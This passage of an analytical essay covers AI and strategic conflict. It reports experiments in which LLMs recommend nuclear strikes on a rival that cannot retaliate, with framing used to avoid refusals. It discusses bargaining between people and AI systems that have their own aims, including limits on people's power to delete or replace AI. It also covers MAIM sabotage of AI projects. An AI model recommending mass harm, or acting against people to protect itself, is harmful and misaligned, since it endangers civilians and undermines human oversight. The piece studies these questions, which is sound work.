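Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, applied the idea behind the dictator game to nuclear weapons. A model advised one of two countries in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them would win the game with no possible retaliation. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win, and they did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent gave each of nine models this decision in four languages, 30 times for each combination of language and starting position. The table shows how often four of them launched.

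| | Far behind | Level | Far ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, English** | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese** | 90% | 17% | 0% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6, English** | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6, Japanese** | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, English** | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, Japanese** | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| **GPT-5.2, English** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
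| **GPT-5.2, Japanese** | 100% | 93% | 97% |

Any restraint here must come from a built-in limit, because the rival can't respond and launching makes victory certain. Some models had such a limit but usually launched anyway when holding back meant losing. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time, even when its country was far ahead and would almost certainly have won without a strike. Launching then only removed the last bit of doubt, just as the system with the pink car might spend extra resources to be surer of success. GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's open-ended games would have poorly predicted how it treats a helpless rival.

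The effect of Japanese seems to come from the language in which a model reasons. In a scenario where the model's country was far ahead, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to think in. It launched in 93% of runs when it read and reasoned in English, in 37% when it read English and reasoned in Japanese, and in 7% when it did both in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on the victims. Claude's reasoning fits this to some extent, since its Japanese answers often mentioned the moral cost of a strike, which the instructions never did. In the English runs of the main experiment, Claude launched in one of the 13 cases where its reasoning used moral terms and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't.

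This makes the limit look fragile. The instruction to reason in English had raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%. A designer who wants mild optimization needs a limit that holds when the wording changes like this. Touchent also presented the decision as a move in a board game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. People who wipe out armies in board games wouldn't necessarily do so in a war, and the same may be true of models.

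OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Opus, and Gemini models used in these studies, and there is little reason to assume that the newer models behave the same way. Payne sees strong parallels between the characters of the models in his two studies, but OpenAI's GPT-4o mini became more cooperative as the end of a match became more likely, while its GPT-5.2 became more aggressive as a deadline approached.

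### Bargaining between people and AI systems

All these experiments assign the AI system a side. Other, more speculative work is about what would happen if AI systems had aims of their own and people were the other side. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies the bargaining model of war to conflict between people and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human capabilities. According to The Debrief, Goldstein starts from the premise that such systems could plan, act independently and match human power.

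Fearon attributed war between states to private information and commitment problems, and Goldstein thinks both would be especially likely between people and AI systems. People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to see how they reason, and the two sides may interpret the same information differently. AI capabilities could also jump suddenly, which would shift the balance of power before the two sides could adjust a deal.

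The earlier example of the declining state, whose chance of winning a war was about to drop from 0.7 to 0.3, shows why each of these matters. Put people in its place, and suppose they think that the next version of an AI system will bring such a drop with probability *s* and will otherwise change nothing. Attacking is worth 0.6 to them. If they expect the system always to leave them as much as it credibly can, waiting is worth

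0.82 − 0.36*s*,

so they wait unless *s* is above 61%. If they expect it to take all it can get, waiting is worth 0.64 − 0.36*s*, and they attack if *s* is above 11%. Better measurement would tell people more about *s*, and a better understanding of the system's reasoning would tell them which of the two thresholds applies.

Goldstein proposes measuring capabilities better and capping how fast they grow. A cap works like splitting the decline into small steps, which kept the peace in the earlier example. He also suggests designing AI systems to be similar to humans, partly because he fears that humans and AI systems would otherwise lack shared focal points. Systems that learn from human writing may already share many of ours, but they may not keep to the limits they recognize. Payne reports that all three of his models treated the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as a special threshold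 and crossed it anyway.

The argument for a deal depends on people and AI systems having roughly equal power. If AI systems were much weaker, people could switch them off with little loss and wouldn't need a deal. If they were much stronger, the model would still allow a deal, but it might leave people with hardly more than they would get from losing a war. The argument also treats each side as a single player with settled aims, which doesn't describe systems that often change their answer when someone repeats the question.

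AI systems might find it easier to make deals with each other. The forum post *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, revised in July 2026, suggests that advanced systems might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. Such commitments could remove a major cause of conflict between AI systems, but they would help people only if people could check them too.

### Rights that make trade worth repeating

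In 2024 Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib proposed giving AI systems legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. They start with a one-round game between humanity and a single, moderately powerful AI system, in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. Each attacks because it expects the other to. With enforceable rights, the two sides could trade instead, and each trade would give both a reason to keep trading.

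The mechanism resembles a repeated game, except that a victorious attacker loses only the trade and has no retaliation to fear. In the bargaining model, suppose an AI system gets 0.3 a round and would lose 0.1 by fighting a war that gives the winner everything. If its chance of winning is 0.5, war is worth 0.4 to it, and trade that adds 0.1 a round is enough to keep the peace. If its chance is 0.9, trade has to add 0.5. Trade therefore has to be worth most to the AI system when the system needs people least and so gains little from trading with them.

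Supporters can answer that trade benefits even a party that is better at everything, because its time is limited and it gains by leaving some work to others. A very capable system would therefore gain something from trade, but it might gain more by force, so the proposal is most convincing for the moderately powerful system that Salib and Goldstein assume.

The rights must also be credible. Human courts would enforce them, and people could change the law if they came to regret it. An AI system that expected such a change would have the same reason to act early as a declining state. To keep the promise, people would have to give up some of their power to delete or replace AI systems. That power resembles the right to replace partners in the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, where that right increased both cooperation and extortion.

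### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

States may also restrain each other over AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang discuss the race to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it first could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage any such project because of both dangers, and they expect this threat to deter states from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and think it already describes the situation between the leading powers.

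Rivals could start with espionage and then secretly corrupt an AI system's training. If that failed, they could openly attack its data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues consider data centres hard to protect. Missiles can reach anything above ground, and building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees would still be a danger.

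The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" recalls mutual assured destruction, but the mechanism is closer to a preventive attack such as Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor. A government has to act before its rival's AI project succeeds, because afterwards it may be unable to respond. This makes the threat more believable in one respect. A government that expects to be dominated has a strong reason to carry out the threat, while one that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains little by retaliating. Governments don't always act on such reasons, though. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, but it didn't go ahead, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

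The punishment is also much milder than losing one's cities. Suppose success would be worth 100 to a state and the project costs 5. If sabotage destroys the project and does no other harm, the state will go ahead unless the chance of sabotage is above 95%. If sabotage also does other harm worth 50, a chance above 63% is enough to deter the state. So the threat has to be either nearly certain to work or backed by a risk of wider conflict, which is presumably why the listed responses extend beyond AI projects. Relying on the risk of wider conflict brings back the dangers of brinkmanship between nuclear powers.

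*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which discusses deterrence as an alternative to a race, questions how long sabotage will remain possible. Large projects with state support may become very resistant to cyberattacks, and AI could improve the surveillance that catches saboteurs. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that building underground is expensive and that rivals could interfere during the years of construction. They also suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the ABM Treaty kept cities exposed. The argument about expense only partly answers the objection, because a data centre that is exposed to missiles but secure against hackers would still leave missile strikes as the only threat.

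Detection may be the harder problem. A rival has to know that a project exists and tell it apart from the data centres that run everyday AI services. A state must also believe that it will be left alone if it holds back, or it has little reason to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a site complies, though they call this idea speculative. They also say that a state can expect an attack if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk, so a single misjudgement, like that of the United States about Iraq's weapons programmes in 2003, would be enough to cause one.

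Sabotage can escalate too. Hendrycks and colleagues compare their proposal to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant and delayed its nuclear programme without ending it. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. To keep a conflict contained, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear in advance how they rank responses by severity, and that they build large data centres far from cities. Clear steps reduce the risk of misreading an attack, but India also set a clear limit in May 2025, and it did not hold.

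The proposal assumes that the leading powers can all find and disable each other's projects. If one of them could protect its own project and still sabotage the others, the threat would work in only one direction. Progress in AI could create that imbalance, since the leading state would be the first to get better defences against spies and hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope states will use the time to agree on inspections. A state that saw its chances of successful sabotage falling would have a reason to strike before any agreement was reached.
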